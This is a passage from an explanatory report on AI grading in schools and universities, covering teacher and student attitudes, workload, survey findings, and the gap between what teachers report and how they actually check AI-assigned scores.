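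This reason is hard to reconcile with the pilot's main finding, that teachers are happier to delegate comments than scores. If students care about being read, they lose more when AI writes the comments than when it gives the score, because the comments are where a teacher talks to them. Part of the explanation may be that teachers can edit a comment, but not a score, until it sounds like them. One teacher did this by having a chatbot rewrite the AI's feedback in a "teacher voice". The editing makes the comment sound more personal, but it doesn't mean that the teacher has read the essay more closely.

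Finally, teachers want to keep reading pupils' work because it helps them decide what to teach next. The school that planned to give AI no more than half of its comparative judging worried about losing this information. Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't ease that worry, because they don't show what the class misunderstood. A good summary of common mistakes might ease it. Colleague AI collects students' most common questions and misconceptions from their conversations with the AI, and Liu and colleagues report that teachers rated this feature among the most useful parts of the pilot.

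Reading everything takes a lot of time, though. Copeland calculates that a lecturer who sets one 1,500-word essay for 50 students and writes 200 words on each will read and write 85,000 words, about the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. When there is too much to read, teachers mark less thoroughly. Before building the tool, Swanson marked large amounts of daily work only as done or not done. Without AI, that work got no comments, so the case for keeping AI out of it is much weaker than for a final essay.

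### What students accept

Students are more divided about AI grading than the science class suggests. Gallup reports a separate survey in which 39% of US school students born since the late 1990s said that teachers should be allowed to use AI for things like grading, and 31% disagreed. For things like planning lessons, 51% agreed and 20% disagreed. Presumably students mind AI less when it isn't used to grade them.

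In Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*, 77% of pupils wanted their teachers to use AI to support lessons, mainly to plan them and to make difficult work easier to understand. But 73% named a skill their teacher has, such as empathy, that AI could never replace. Neither finding is about grading, so the 77% isn't evidence that pupils support AI marking.

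Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found students often distrust AI as a grader, and warns that universities could damage their reputations by using it this way. Students constantly use AI for their own work while calling it unreliable, so distrust doesn't always stop people from using it. But unlike asking a chatbot for help, having an exam marked by AI is usually not the student's choice.

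Two of the university trials suggest that students want a person involved in marking but don't mind if that person uses AI. Students in the political science courses were slightly happier with feedback if a person had done some of the marking, while those in the machine learning course rated TAs' comments no lower when the TAs had worked from an AI draft. Both results are about the usefulness of feedback, and students can find a comment useful but still reject the grade.

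Researchers could test this directly with the design of the Greek experiment. They would give students the same grade and comment, randomly tell each student that these came from a teacher, an AI, or an AI checked by a teacher, and ask whether the grade was fair. Some grades would need to be too low, because most people accept a good grade from anyone.

Such a test might also show whether students challenge an AI more readily than a teacher, as Swanson thinks they do. A few times, students complained that the tool had taken off points because a screenshot had cut off part of the page or the writing was faint. Swanson gave the points back, and noticed that students who will readily say the AI got it wrong won't say the same to a teacher's face. The handful of appeals in the political science courses is slight evidence against this, but Swanson's students could simply walk up to the desk. If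 Swanson is right, an AI draft score makes it easier for shy students to get errors corrected, as long as the teacher then marks the work again by hand, which Swanson and a school administrator agreed should happen.

### Where self-reports and behaviour differ

Polls can record what teachers are willing to say about AI grading but not how carefully they check scores, because a teacher who misses an error doesn't know about it. The Greek teachers voiced doubts about AI scoring soon after leaving much of a wrong score in place. The Singapore teachers often chose the AI's scores when these weren't labelled, and soon afterwards they too voiced doubts.

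Some teachers who mark with AI probably don't admit it to a union or a polling company, because grading is the use of AI that schools most often discourage and students may resent it. Other teachers, who are keen on AI, may tick "marking" after trying it once. Nobody can tell from the polls which error is bigger.

The reasons people give are even harder to check. A teacher who says only a person can take responsibility for a grade may mean it, or may be tired of learning new software. The Washington teachers, who talked a lot about setup problems, might have trusted the scores more if the software had been easier to use. To find out which reasons matter, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by showing some teachers good evidence that the AI is accurate and seeing whether they use it more.

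Polls and logs on the same people would also help, and the Washington pilot had both. In the median class, the AI scored 92% of the work handed in, yet teachers said they distrusted its scores. The two findings are compatible, because the researchers had asked teachers to try the tool and students could start the AI grading themselves. It matters more whether the teachers corrected the scores afterwards, as they said they did. Tian and colleagues report how much work the AI scored and how often students resubmitted, but not how often a teacher changed a score.
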